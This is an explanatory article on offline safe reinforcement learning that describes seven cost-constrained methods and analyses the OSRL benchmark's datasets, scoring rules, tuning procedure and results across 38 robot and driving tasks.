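# How Well Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods Keep to Cost Limits: The OSRL Benchmark

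## Learning under a cost limit from recorded data: the problem and the methods proposed by early 2023

Offline safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from a fixed set of recordings with no new trials. The policy should earn as much reward as possible while keeping a separate penalty, the cost, under a set limit. This is of interest in fields such as driving and industrial robotics, where learning by trial and error would cause real collisions. In 2023 a team at Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind released the OSRL benchmark, a shared test for such methods. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes its 38 datasets and the seven methods the team ran on them. All seven were in print by early 2023, and they take quite different approaches to the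 problem.

### The task and its formal statement

One task in the benchmark puts a simulated car on an open floor. The car earns a small reward for moving toward a goal and a large one for reaching it. A new goal then appears at a random spot, and the episode runs for 1,000 steps. Hazards are scattered across the floor, often between the car and the goal. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains that in this family of simulators, contact with a hazard adds to the cost but does not necessarily slow the car down. Driving straight through hazards therefore often earns the most reward.

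In the offline version, the learner doesn't use the simulator and learns only from a file of past drives, some careful and some reckless. Each drive is a trajectory, which records the states, actions, rewards and costs at each step of one episode.

The formal name for the problem is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a distribution of starting states, a reward function, and a cost function that is never negative. Write R(τ) for the total reward along a trajectory τ and C(τ) for the total cost. The problem is then to find the policy π that solves

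maximize E[R(τ)] subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ κ

where the averages run over the trajectories that π itself produces, and κ is the cost limit. The limit binds only the average. With κ = 20, a car that runs up a cost of 60 on one drive in four and nothing on the others complies, since its average is 15. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this a soft constraint, as opposed to a hard one that forbids any violation at any step.

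### Why recordings make the limit hard to keep

Most reinforcement learning methods rest on a value function Q(s, a), which predicts the total future reward after taking action a in state s. Training pulls each prediction toward a target that contains another prediction:

r + γ·Q(s′, π(s′))

Here r is the recorded reward, s′ the next state, π(s′) the action the new policy would take there, and γ a discount factor below 1. If the recordings contain nothing similar to that action in that state, the neural network has to estimate Q(s′, π(s′)) far from its data, and errors in the estimate spread backward into the values of earlier states. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*.

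Even if the errors in the value estimates are not biased upward overall, a policy that picks the highest-valued action tends to choose actions whose values are overestimated. In ordinary reinforcement learning this does limited harm, because the policy tries the overrated action and the worse-than-expected outcome lowers the estimate. When learning from a fixed dataset, the policy can't try the action, so the estimate isn't corrected in this way.

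Fujimoto and colleagues showed how much this matters in an experiment on a simulated hopping robot. They trained two agents with the same algorithm on the same growing pool of data. One agent chose the actions that filled the pool, and the other only learned from it. The second agent did far worse in every trial. In another run, they supplied only expert data, but the learner still came to favor non-expert actions whose values it overestimated, and it failed to learn the task.

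A safe method usually needs a second such function, a cost critic, which predicts future cost instead of future reward. Extrapolation error does more harm in a cost critic than in a reward critic, for a reason given in both *COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) and *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023). Maximizing reward only requires ranking the actions correctly, and reward estimates that are all off by the same amount still give the right ranking. A cost estimate has to be right in absolute terms, because the method checks it against the fixed number κ. An estimate that is slightly too low makes the policy unsafe, and one that is too high makes the policy give up reward unnecessarily.

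The second of these papers illustrates the danger with a toy example. In some state, three actions bring rewards of 1, 2 and 3 and costs of 0, 0 and 10, but the dataset contains only the first two actions. In the data, reward rises from the first action to the second while cost stays at zero, so a learner may well predict that the third action has the highest reward and no cost. A policy that always takes the top-rated action then incurs a cost of 10 every time it reaches that state.

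### Imitation: BC-All and BC-Safe

Behavior cloning avoids these problems by not estimating values. It treats each recorded state as an input and the recorded action as its label, and trains a network to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. BC-All trains on every trajectory, so if half the recorded drives are reckless, it learns from them as much as from the careful ones. BC-Safe trains only on trajectories whose total cost is at most κ.

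Neither method's training objective includes reward, so neither is trained to improve on the recorded behavior. BC-Safe also requires refiltering the data and retraining for every new κ, and a strict limit may leave it few drives to learn from. Xu and colleagues also objected that the discarded trajectories contain the high-reward moves. They argued that a good learner should be able to stitch together pieces of safe and unsafe drives into a drive that stays within the limit and earns more reward than the careful drivers did.

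The CPQ and CDT papers therefore both included BC-Safe as a control, to check whether the more elaborate methods do any real reinforcement learning or merely copy the data.

### A price on cost: BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag

The standard tool for constrained problems, long in use where trials are possible, is the Lagrangian method. It folds the limit into the objective with a multiplier λ ≥ 0 that works as a price on cost:

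maximize E[R] − λ·(E[C] − κ)

Nobody knows the right price beforehand, so training adjusts it. After each round the plain method sets

λ ← max(0, λ + K_I·(J_C − κ))

where J_C is the current policy's average cost and K_I is a step size. The price climbs while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under.

Stooke and colleagues noticed that this update is what engineers call integral control: it responds to the accumulated sum of past errors and to nothing else. Such controllers react late. Cost overshoots the limit, the price keeps climbing until well after cost has turned, the policy becomes too cautious, and the cycle starts again. Their remedy was the full PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative) familiar from industrial machinery:

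λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)

Here Δ is the current excess J_C − κ, I is the running sum of past excesses, floored at zero, and ∂ is the latest rise in cost, or zero if cost fell. The proportional term makes the multiplier respond immediately and damps the oscillation. The derivative term raises the multiplier when cost is rising, even before cost reaches the limit. Setting K_P = K_D = 0 gives the earlier method. On Safety Gym tasks, the proportional term removed most of the oscillation while reward stayed high over a wide range of settings.

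All of that work was online, meaning that each iteration ran the current policy and measured its cost. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag apply the same idea to fixed data without running the policy, so their controller has to rely on a cost critic's prediction of the policy's cost.

What they add is a way of staying near the data. BCQ-Lag builds on BCQ, the method Fujimoto and colleagues designed against extrapolation error. A generative model, trained to imitate the recorded actions, proposes n candidates a₁, …, aₙ for the current state. A second network ξ may shift each candidate by at most Φ, and the policy takes the adjusted candidate with the highest value:

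π(s) = the aᵢ + ξ(s, aᵢ) with the largest Q(s, aᵢ + ξ(s, aᵢ))

This is close to behavior cloning when n = 1 and Φ = 0, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning, including its extrapolation problem, as n and Φ grow. BEAR instead lets the policy choose any action but penalizes the statistical distance (the maximum mean discrepancy) between its actions and the recorded ones. The "Lag" versions subtract λ times the predicted cost from the predicted reward. In the benchmark's implementation, both use the PID rule with gains of 0.1, 0.003 and 0.001.

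Xu and colleagues, who used both combinations as baselines, thought the approach was flawed in principle because it requires both low cost and closeness to the data. These requirements conflict whenever the data include unsafe behavior, since a policy that matches the data will reproduce that behavior. In their runs, BEAR-Lag had two multipliers, one for each requirement, which rose alternately until the reward had little effect. BCQ-Lag did better, but its learning curve zigzagged for a similar reason.

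### CPQ: treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), their own proposal, drops the closeness demand and moves the caution into the cost critic. It has three steps.

The first step inflates the predicted cost of unfamiliar actions. Before the main training, CPQ fits a conditional variational autoencoder, a generative model that compresses each state-action pair into a short code. Codes of familiar actions stay near a standard bell curve. When the policy proposes an action whose code lies further from that curve than a threshold d, CPQ flags it. The cost critic Q_c then minimizes

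(ordinary prediction error on the data) − α·(average Q_c over flagged actions)

so its values rise for flagged actions, while the error term holds them in place for recorded ones. The weight α tunes itself and stops growing once the flagged actions exceed a target of 1.5 times the cost limit.

In the second step, the reward critic Q_r learns only from next actions that pass the cost test:

Q_r(s, a) ← r + γ·E[ 1(Q_c(s′, a′) ≤ κ) · Q_r(s′, a′) ]

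The indicator 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A next action contributes zero if its estimated cost is too high, whether because the data show it is costly or because the action is unfamiliar. Zero is the lowest possible value, since the method's formal setting assumes rewards are never negative. In the third step, the policy is trained with the same filter, maximizing 1(Q_c(s, a) ≤ κ)·Q_r(s, a).

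CPQ does not weight cost with a multiplier λ. Xu and colleagues had tried the usual penalty with the inflated critic, but it worked badly because the inflation also raised cost estimates for familiar actions near the edge of the data. The filter is still partly affected by this problem. It also applies the limit in each state, which is stricter than the CMDP's average limit, so CPQ should err toward caution when its critic is accurate. If the critic underestimates a dangerous action's cost and the autoencoder finds the action familiar, CPQ has no other safeguard against choosing it.

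The paper's tests used three simulated walking robots, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Cost was the torque the policy applied to the joints, with a limit of 30 on the discounted total. Each dataset held two million samples, half from a safe, low-reward policy and half from an unsafe, high-reward one. CPQ stayed under the limit and got more reward than BCQ-Lag, BEAR-Lag, BC-Safe and an older method, CBPL. CBPL diverged on all three robots. CPQ's cost was sometimes well below the limit, which the paper attributes to false alarms from the autoencoder.

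Torque is a relatively easy cost to learn because the policy chooses it directly at every step, so a critic can estimate much of the cost from the action. Collisions with hazards are harder to learn because they depend on where the car is and where it is heading, and most steps provide no cost signal.

### COptiDICE: reweighting the dataset

Lee and colleagues saw a different weakness in the usual designs, which train a policy, a critic and a multiplier at once, each chasing the other two. COptiDICE works instead with the state-action distribution d(s, a): how often, with later steps discounted, a policy visits state s and takes action a there. Reward and cost are both simple averages under d, so the whole problem becomes a search for the best d:

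maximize E_d[r] − α·D(d ‖ d_D) subject to E_d[c] ≤ κ

Here d_D is the distribution in the dataset and D measures the distance between d and d_D, so α sets how strongly the method favors staying near the data. The limit in this version applies to average cost per step. A further condition keeps d physically possible by requiring visits to each state to match the arrivals from other states and from the start.

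The algorithm never handles d itself. It solves for the ratio w(s, a) = d(s, a) / d_D(s, a), which says how much more or less often the wanted policy would make each recorded move. This ratio has a closed form. It grows with the quantity

e(s, a) = r − λc + γν(s′) − ν(s)

and drops to zero when e is low enough. The function ν comes from the matching condition and plays the part of a value function, while λ is the familiar price on cost. As Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, put it, the method amounts to ordinary offline learning on a penalized reward, r − λc.

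The ratio also gives a cost estimate without a separate critic, by averaging the recorded costs after multiplying each by its w. Lee and colleagues found that a policy trained to keep this estimate under the limit often broke the limit once it ran, so they use an upper bound on the estimate instead. The algorithm looks for the reweighting of the data samples, within a distance ε of the original data, that gives the highest estimated cost, and uses that cost to adjust λ. A larger ε gives a more cautious policy.

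COptiDICE then uses the ratio w to train a policy by weighted cloning. The policy learns to imitate the recorded actions, each weighted in proportion to w, by maximizing the average of w(s, a)·log π(a|s). The method can therefore only reweight actions in the data. Kim and colleagues later pointed out that w can be zero for every recorded action in a state, in which case the policy learns nothing about what to do there.

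Lee and colleagues first tested COptiDICE on 10,000 small random CMDPs with a cost limit of 0.1. When the data came from a policy that broke the limit, with a cost of 0.11, only COptiDICE generally kept to it; simple cloning and two table-based methods did not. They then tested it on simulated robots from the Real-World RL suite, including a walker, a quadruped and a humanoid, with a cost of 1 for each step in violation. In the main datasets, 80 percent of the trajectories met the limit. COptiDICE kept to the limit more reliably than cloning of the whole dataset, CRR (an offline method that ignores cost) and CRR with a Lagrangian penalty. It also earned much more reward than cloning. Lee and colleagues did not compare it with cloning of the safe trajectories alone, the control that Xu and colleagues had used.

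### CDT: asking for a reward and a cost

The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), from February 2023, is a sequence model of the kind used in language models. It extends the Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from a desired reward, and it uses neither value estimates nor a multiplier. Its input covers the last K steps, each with the state, the action, the reward still to come in the episode (R_t) and the cost still to come (C_t). In training, R_t and C_t are sums over the rest of the recorded trajectory. The network thus learns what drivers did in a given situation when they went on to collect, say, 80 more reward and incur 10 more cost.

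At deployment, the user sets the initial reward and cost targets, with the cost target C₁ equal to the cost limit. After every step, the program subtracts the reward just earned from the reward target and the cost just incurred from the cost target. For example, if a car starts with a reward target of 80 and a cost target of 10, then earns a reward of 2 and incurs a cost of 1 for touching a hazard in one step, its new targets are 78 and 9.

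*CORMA* (2026) still describes CDT in these terms. Users can change CDT's cost limit after training, while the other six methods have to be retrained for a new limit.

The network runs into difficulty when it is asked for a result that no recorded trajectory has achieved, such as a very high reward at a very low cost. It then has to miss one target or the other, and the plain design does not determine which. Liu and colleagues dealt with this by adding invented examples to the dataset. They draw a cost target κ′ and a reward target ρ above anything on record at that cost. They then copy the recorded trajectory with the highest reward among those whose cost is at most κ′, and change the copy's reward and cost labels to match the two targets. Training on these copies leads the network to imitate the highest-reward trajectory within the cost target when the requested reward is out of reach.

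The second change is that CDT samples its actions from a probability distribution it outputs, with a bonus for keeping that distribution broad. In the toy case above, a policy that chose the three actions in proportion to their rewards would take the dangerous one half the time. Its average cost would be 5 instead of 10, which is still hardly safe.

Both changes lowered the average cost in the paper's own tests on five tasks, in which cars, drones and a four-legged "ant" ran along a track or in a circle. Full CDT averaged 0.72 times the cost limit. Without the invented examples it averaged 1.54 times the limit, and with a deterministic policy 4.55 times, although one task at 17.5 accounts for most of that last average. The authors acknowledge that CDT has no rigorous safety guarantee, that it needs reward and cost readings at every step while it runs, and that badly chosen targets can still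 worsen its results.

### Claims that did not share a yardstick

By this point CPQ, COptiDICE and CDT had each performed best in the paper that introduced it, but the papers measured different things. The CPQ paper measured discounted torque on datasets that were half unsafe, while the COptiDICE paper measured the average rate of violations, mostly on data that were four-fifths safe. The two teams worked at the same time, and neither compared its method with the other's. Lee and colleagues wrote that no standard dataset for the problem existed, so they generated their own, as Xu and colleagues had done.

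The CDT paper compared the methods on its five tasks, where the earlier claims did not hold up well. CPQ incurred no cost on one task and 9.7 times the limit on another. COptiDICE exceeded the limit on three of the five. Only CDT and BC-Safe stayed within it on every task, and CDT earned more reward, 83 to 71 on a scale where 0 and 100 mark the lowest and highest returns in the data. The team had again created its own tasks and datasets, and had collected all the data with a single algorithm. Largely the same team released the far larger shared collection a few months later.

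## The 2023 benchmark: its datasets, its test procedure and its definition of safe

Liu and colleagues described the benchmark in a preprint in June 2023 and in an article in the *Journal of Data-centric Machine Learning Research* in July 2024. They released it as three software packages. FSRL (Fast Safe Reinforcement Learning) contains the online algorithms that generated the data. DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning) contains the datasets and connects them to the simulators. OSRL (Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning) contains the offline methods being tested and trained policies for every dataset. Later papers usually call the whole release the DSRL benchmark.

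The datasets follow the format of D4RL, a widely used collection for offline reinforcement learning without cost limits. Each file lists the state, action, next state and reward at every step, and marks where episodes end. The only addition to the D4RL format is a cost for every step.

### Thirty-eight tasks in three simulators

The release covers 38 tasks and more than 75,000 trajectories. Safety-Gymnasium, a family of simulators, supplies 21 of the tasks. In 16 of them, a car or a simpler robot called Point has to reach goals, press buttons, push a box or drive in a circle, each at two difficulty levels. In the other five, a robot such as the Ant or the Hopper has to move forward without exceeding a speed limit.

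Bullet-Safety-Gym provides eight similar but shorter tasks, in which a ball, a car, a drone or an ant moves along a track or in a circle. The last nine tasks come from MetaDrive, a driving simulator, and combine easy, medium and hard roads with sparse, average and dense traffic. In MetaDrive, collisions, leaving the road and speeding add to the cost.

| Simulator | Tasks | Maximum steps per episode | Trajectories per task | Highest episode cost in the data | Cost limits tested |
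|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 21 | 500 or 1,000 | 895 to 4,407 | 100 to 400 | 20, 40, 80 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 8 | 100 to 500 | 651 to 5,728 | 40 to 200 | 10, 20, 40 |
| MetaDrive | 9 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 or 85 | 10, 20, 40 |

The same limit can be strict on one task and loose on another. In Bullet-Safety-Gym's CarRun task, no recorded episode has a cost above 40, so at a limit of 40 the entire dataset is safe and BC-Safe trains on the same data as BC-All. In Safety-Gymnasium's harder car-circle task, recorded costs go up to 400, and the loosest limit, 80, is a fifth of that maximum.

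### How the team made the recordings

For the two robot simulators, the team collected data by training online safe reinforcement learning algorithms from the *FSRL* package, gradually raising or lowering the cost limit during training and recording the episodes. The package has seven such algorithms, four of which use the PID rule to set the penalty on cost. Varying the algorithm, its settings and the limit produced a mixture of careful and reckless behavior.

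A policy usually becomes less random as it learns, and if this happens too early, it may not adapt when the cost limit changes. The team therefore kept a minimum amount of randomness in the policies' actions throughout.

The quality of these algorithms matters because the datasets need examples from agents that perform tasks well and safely, as well as from unsafe agents. According to the *FSRL* documentation, an earlier and widely copied implementation of one of the algorithms, Constrained Policy Optimization, broke the cost limits in its own developers' tests. The documentation attributes this to the code and settings, and reports that FSRL's version performs well on safety in most tasks.

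MetaDrive's recordings instead come from a car that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a set of rules for keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead. The team varied how aggressively the car drove.

For each task, Liu and colleagues merged the trajectories from their runs and then removed some of them. They drew a cost-reward plot, which shows each trajectory as a dot with total cost on the horizontal axis and total reward on the vertical, and used a density filter to delete some of the trajectories where dots crowded together. They aimed to cover as many combinations of cost and reward as possible. Two trajectories with the same totals can take quite different routes, and the team acknowledges that some of the deleted ones may not have been redundant.

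Thinning also reduces the share of trajectories from crowded regions and increases the share with unusual totals. This particularly affects BC-All, which imitates the whole dataset, so its scores partly reflect how the team thinned the data.

### Lucky episodes

In the cost-reward plots for the Bullet-Safety-Gym and speed-limit tasks, the best high-cost episodes generally have higher rewards than the best low-cost ones. These tasks involve little randomness, so an episode's total reward and cost depend mostly on how the policy behaves.

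The Goal, Button and Push tasks show no such clear rise. Their layouts are random, so an agent may start with a clear path to its goal and collect a high reward at no cost, even if its policy is unsafe. Liu and colleagues call these starts "lucky". On these tasks, the trade-off between reward and cost appears only in averages over several episodes, such as the training curves of the policies that generated the data.

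When starts are random, one episode is weak evidence of a policy's average cost. This is a problem for any method that judges behavior by single-episode totals. BC-Safe's filter keeps trajectories in which reckless driving happened to incur little cost, and BC-Safe then learns to drive that way. CDT has a similar problem, because some of its examples of high reward at low cost are due to a favorable layout.

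### How the benchmark scores reward and cost

Rewards differ greatly in size from task to task, so Liu and colleagues rescale them:

normalized reward = (R_π − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

Here R_π is the reward the policy earns per episode, and r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest episode rewards recorded for the task. The preprint's formula multiplies the result by 100, although its tables use the 0-to-1 scale. Both r_min and r_max stay fixed even when a researcher alters the dataset with the filters in *DSRL*, which the team used for some additional tests.

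The highest recorded reward may come from an episode that broke the cost limit. On tasks where reward rises with cost, a safe policy may therefore be unable to reach a normalized reward of 1, and 0.6 could be close to the best score possible within the limit.

The cost score is a ratio to the limit:

normalized cost = (C_π + ε) / (κ + ε)

C_π is the policy's cost per episode and κ is the limit. The small constant ε prevents division by zero when the limit is zero, and is set to 0 otherwise. The benchmark's tests use only nonzero limits, so the score is always C_π / κ. A policy with a cost of 30 under a limit of 20 scores 1.5.

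A method counts as safe on a task if its average normalized cost is below 1. Liu and colleagues rank safety above reward, and their results table highlights the highest reward among the safe methods. An agent that stands still and incurs no cost counts as safe, so its failure to do the task shows up only in its reward score.

Earlier studies in safe reinforcement learning had tested agents at a single cost limit. The team wanted to see whether a method could adapt to different limits, but most of the methods need retraining for each one, and testing many would have meant training thousands of policies. They therefore used three limits per task. A low limit is harder because few recorded trajectories stay within it and many high-reward ones exceed it.

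At each of the three cost limits, the researchers trained policies with three random seeds, which control random parts of training such as the network's starting weights. They ran each resulting policy for 20 episodes, so a published score averages 3 × 3 × 20 = 180 episodes. The experiments took more than 50,000 hours of processor time and 800 hours on graphics chips in total.

The scores come from the final checkpoint, which is the policy at the end of training. Picking the best policy from any point in training would require testing every checkpoint in the simulator. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) still follows this rule. It trained one rival method for the same fixed number of steps as the others and scored that method's final policy, on the grounds that standard methods in the benchmark do not assume access to the simulator during training.

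### What the average over three limits hides

Suppose a policy ignores the cost limit altogether and incurs the same cost C whatever the limit is. On a Safety-Gymnasium task its average normalized cost is

(C/20 + C/40 + C/80) / 3 ≈ 0.0292·C

which is below 1 whenever C is below about 34.3. Such a policy can therefore exceed the strictest limit by 70 percent and still count as safe. With the limits of 10, 20 and 40 in the other two simulators, the cutoff is about 17.1. Liu and colleagues do not give these figures, but they follow from the formula and the limits.

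BC-All is a policy of this kind because it never uses the limit. On PointGoal1, the easier of the Point robot's goal-reaching tasks, its published normalized cost is 0.95, so it counts as safe. Dividing 0.95 by 0.0292 implies a raw cost of about 33 per episode. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, retrained BC-All on the same task and measured a cost of 36.94, which is reasonably close.

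| Cost limit | Implied normalized cost of BC-All on PointGoal1 | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.63 | No |
| 40 | 0.81 | Yes |
| 80 | 0.41 | Yes |
| Average | 0.95 | Counts as safe |

The word "safe" here would badly mislead someone who needs a robot to stay under the limit of 20. The published error margin for this score, ±0.07, doesn't help much either. Liu and colleagues describe it as the standard deviation over all 180 episodes, but the differences between the three limits would by themselves produce a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it is more likely to be the spread between seeds.

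A method that does respond to the limit can also exceed one limit and still pass on average. If its cost were 50 under the limit of 20 and zero under the other two, its normalized costs would be 2.5, 0 and 0, and the average of 0.83 would pass. Conversely, a large enough violation at the strictest limit makes a method count as unsafe overall, even if it complies at the other two.

The team set out to measure how a method performs across a range of limits, and an average is a reasonable summary of that. It is less useful to someone interested in one particular limit, who needs the result for that limit. The *DSRL* package lets researchers set any limit, and some later papers have chosen stricter ones.

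### Tuning with the simulator

Each method has hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty that someone has to choose before training. Liu and colleagues chose them by running trained policies in the simulator and measuring the results. The journal article describes three steps:

1. Remove the cost limit and adjust general settings, such as the learning rate and the size of the networks, until the agent can complete the task.
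2. Set a cost limit of 40 and search over the settings that govern safety, such as the penalty coefficient in the Lagrangian methods, for the combination with the best overall performance.
3. Search over settings peculiar to each method, such as the number of attention heads in CDT.

A real user of offline learning could not do this. A company training a delivery robot purely from old recordings, for example, would have to run each candidate policy on the street to count its collisions, which offline learning is meant to avoid.

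The team did this to test the methods' "maximum capabilities" without bias. It acknowledges that researchers have not settled how to tune offline methods without a simulator, and leaves that problem aside. The choice is fair for comparing algorithms, but it probably makes the scores better than a user without a simulator could expect.

Because the simulator was used to help choose each method's settings, breaking the cost limit in this benchmark is stronger evidence against a method than keeping to it is evidence in its favor. A method that kept to the limit might not have done so if its settings had been chosen without the simulator.

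The search was not exhaustive, which limits this argument. The methods share most of their common settings, and CDT uses one fixed set for all 38 tasks, so further tuning for a particular task might fix some of the failures. The team also tuned the safety settings at a limit of 40, which is the middle limit for Safety-Gymnasium but the loosest for the other two simulators, where the methods also had to meet limits of 10 and 20.

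Tuning of this kind is common in offline reinforcement learning, and it has drawn criticism. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, which examines methods that maximize reward alone, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) argue that many papers in effect train a set of policies, try them in the simulator and report the best, usually without stating how many trials this took. A higher score may then reflect a better algorithm or just more tuning, and scores from different papers are often not comparable. The benchmark avoids part of this problem because one team tuned all seven methods by the same procedure. But the benchmark article doesn't state how many simulator runs each method received, and methods with more settings than behavior cloning have more to gain from tuning.

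Jackson and colleagues propose making the trials part of the test. Each method has a fixed range for every setting, and these ranges are the same for all datasets. The tester trains policies with settings drawn at random from the ranges, and a selection program then tests the policies one episode at a time. After a given number of episodes, the program picks the policy that looks best, and the method's score is that policy's true average reward. Repeating this for different numbers of episodes shows how much a method depends on trials.

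None of the ten existing methods tested with the procedure did consistently well across the nine datasets. Running more trials did not always help at first. For a simulated hopping robot, one method produced some policies that had a mediocre average but better best episodes than policies that were superior overall. Over the first few trials, the selection program became more likely to select one of the mediocre policies.

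Costs would present the same difficulty. A policy that has a cost of 120 on one drive in four and no cost on the others averages 30 per drive, well over a limit of 20. But a tester who watches a single drive has a three-in-four chance of seeing no cost.

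## What the benchmark found: broken limits, idle policies and a strong simple baseline

None of the seven methods kept to the cost limit on all 38 tasks. The 2024 journal article by Liu and colleagues has the fullest set of scores. The preprint's main table covers only 23 tasks, and some of its figures differ. These results date from 2023–24, and later teams, including Haroon and Fleming, have retrained some of the methods.

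The article doesn't report how often each method was safe, but readers can count this from its scores for individual tasks. As before, "safe" means that normalized cost, averaged over the three limits, is below 1.

| Method | Safe tasks (of 38) | Safe tasks with reward of at least 0.05 | Highest normalized cost on any task |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 31 | 29 | 3.38 |
| CDT | 21 | 21 | 2.53 |
| CPQ | 20 | 6 | 12.51 |
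| BEAR-Lag | 14 | 6 | 7.78 |
| BCQ-Lag | 8 | 8 | 18.21 |
| COptiDICE | 8 | 8 | 8.61 |
| BC-All | 7 | 7 | 13.10 |

Only 109 of the 266 combinations of method and task (41 percent) were safe. Every method broke the cost limit on four tasks: the harder button task for the Point robot, both car-circle tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, and BallRun in Bullet-Safety-Gym.

The third column separates useful policies from nearly idle ones. A normalized reward of 0 matches the reward of the worst recorded episode, so a policy that scores below 0.05 has achieved almost nothing. The 0.05 cutoff is arbitrary, but raising it to 0.1 would leave CPQ with the same six tasks and BEAR-Lag with five.

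The averages for each simulator, with reward first and cost second, show how far over the limit the typical failure was.

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 |
| CDT | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 |
| CPQ | 0.27 / 2.79 | 0.33 / 1.12 | −0.06 / 0.06 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.39 / 2.70 | 0.48 / 3.80 | 0.02 / 0.39 |
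| BCQ-Lag | 0.50 / 3.29 | 0.74 / 3.11 | 0.54 / 2.05 |
| COptiDICE | 0.37 / 2.65 | 0.55 / 2.55 | 0.58 / 2.77 |
| BC-All | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.42 / 2.06 |

### CPQ: reckless on some tasks, idle on others

CPQ was safe on a respectable 20 tasks, but its reward was below 0.05 on 14 of them. Nine of those 14 are the MetaDrive driving tasks, where CPQ's cost never rose above 0.08 and its reward was always negative, meaning it earned less than the worst recorded drive. These scores suggest that the car hardly moved.

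By contrast, CPQ earned the highest reward of any method on all four Button tasks but broke the cost limit on each. The worst case was CarButton2, the harder of the car's two Button tasks, where CPQ had a reward of 0.37 and a cost of 12.51.

That cost is higher than anything in the data could account for. The most expensive recorded episode on CarButton2 cost 300. A policy that incurred 300 in every episode would score

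(300/20 + 300/40 + 300/80) / 3 = 8.75

so CPQ's average cost must have exceeded 300 under at least one of the three limits. In other words, its typical episode there was worse than the most reckless one it had learned from.

CPQ worked on some tasks. It earned a reward of 0.71 at a cost of 0.33 on the Bullet-Safety-Gym car-circle task, and 0.57 at a cost of 0.35 on PointGoal1. But a user with only recorded data would have no obvious way to know before training whether CPQ would produce a policy that works.

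BEAR-Lag was also often safe because it did very little. It was safe on all nine MetaDrive tasks with an average reward of 0.02, and its highest reward in any safe result was 0.22. On AntVelocity, one of the speed-limit tasks, BEAR-Lag and CPQ both had zero cost and a reward of −1.01, far below that of the worst recording.

### Methods that often cost more than ignoring the limit

COptiDICE had the highest average reward in MetaDrive, 0.58, but it was unsafe on all nine tasks, with costs between 1.68 and 5.44. On PointCircle2, the harder circle task for the Point robot, its cost reached 8.61.

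BC-All is a useful comparison because it does not take cost into account. COptiDICE incurred a higher cost than BC-All on 23 of the 38 tasks, and BCQ-Lag did so on 25, though sometimes by a small margin. Unlike BC-All, both methods also optimize for reward, and on many tasks this evidently affected their behavior more than the cost limit did. BCQ-Lag also had the highest cost in the benchmark, 18.21 on HalfCheetahVelocity.

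COptiDICE had done much better in its own paper, mostly on data that were four-fifths safe. A different mix of data might explain some of the gap. *Offline Algorithms*, a documentation page for the separate software library OmniSafe, reports a partial test of this. OmniSafe's developers collected their own data for the easier Point and car circle tasks, trained four methods with a cost limit of 25, and varied the proportion of safe trajectories.

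All 24 average costs were over the limit, and the lowest was 41. As the data became safer, COptiDICE's cost fell from 91 to 49 on the car task, but on the Point task it fell from 67 to 54 and then rose to 70. BCQ-Lag's cost fell on both tasks but never below 77. So the failures on these tasks do not depend on the benchmark team's data or code, and a larger share of safe recordings was not enough to bring costs within the limit.

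### BC-Safe against CDT

BC-Safe, a simple baseline, was safe on ten more tasks than CDT, the method with the next most. A slightly different cost threshold would not change that lead much. If costs up to 1.1 were allowed, BC-Safe would be safe on 34 tasks and CDT on 24. If costs had to be below 0.9, they would be safe on 29 and 16. But another simple baseline, BC-All, was safe on fewer tasks than any other method.

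BC-Safe trades reward for safety. It was the only safe method on five tasks, but three of these were Button tasks that it barely performed, where its rewards were 0.06, 0.07 and −0.01.

CDT and BC-Safe were both safe on 18 tasks. CDT had the higher reward on 15 of them and BC-Safe on two, and they tied on one. Over the 18 tasks, CDT's reward averaged 0.53 and BC-Safe's 0.39. In MetaDrive, CDT averaged 0.42 overall and BC-Safe 0.18, but this somewhat overstates CDT's performance within the limit, because its two highest rewards, 0.87 and 0.88, came on tasks where it broke the limit. On the six MetaDrive tasks where both were safe, CDT averaged 0.30 and BC-Safe 0.14, still about a twofold difference.

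Liu and colleagues report that CDT outperforms BC-Safe on most tasks, but their claim that it "generally yields higher rewards while maintaining safety" is too generous. CDT broke the cost limit on 17 of 38 tasks, and its average cost was slightly above 1 in two of the three simulators. In Safety-Gymnasium it was safe on only 9 of 21 tasks.

Whether the second part is right depends on what counts as outperforming. The CDT paper, also by Liu and colleagues, ranks any safe policy above any unsafe one, two safe policies by higher reward, and two unsafe policies by lower cost. By that rule, CDT did better on 20 of the 38 tasks, BC-Safe did better on 17, and they tied on one, so CDT won on "most tasks", but only just. The CDT paper's seven authors are all among the benchmark's eleven, so a favorable summary of CDT deserves some extra scrutiny. To their credit, they published the scores needed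 to check it.

CDT looks better on other measures from the same scores. On the 34 tasks where at least one method was safe, CDT had the highest reward among the safe methods 16 times, compared with nine for BC-Safe. When CDT broke the limit, it usually exceeded it by less than the other methods did. Its highest cost was 2.53, lower than the highest cost of any other method.

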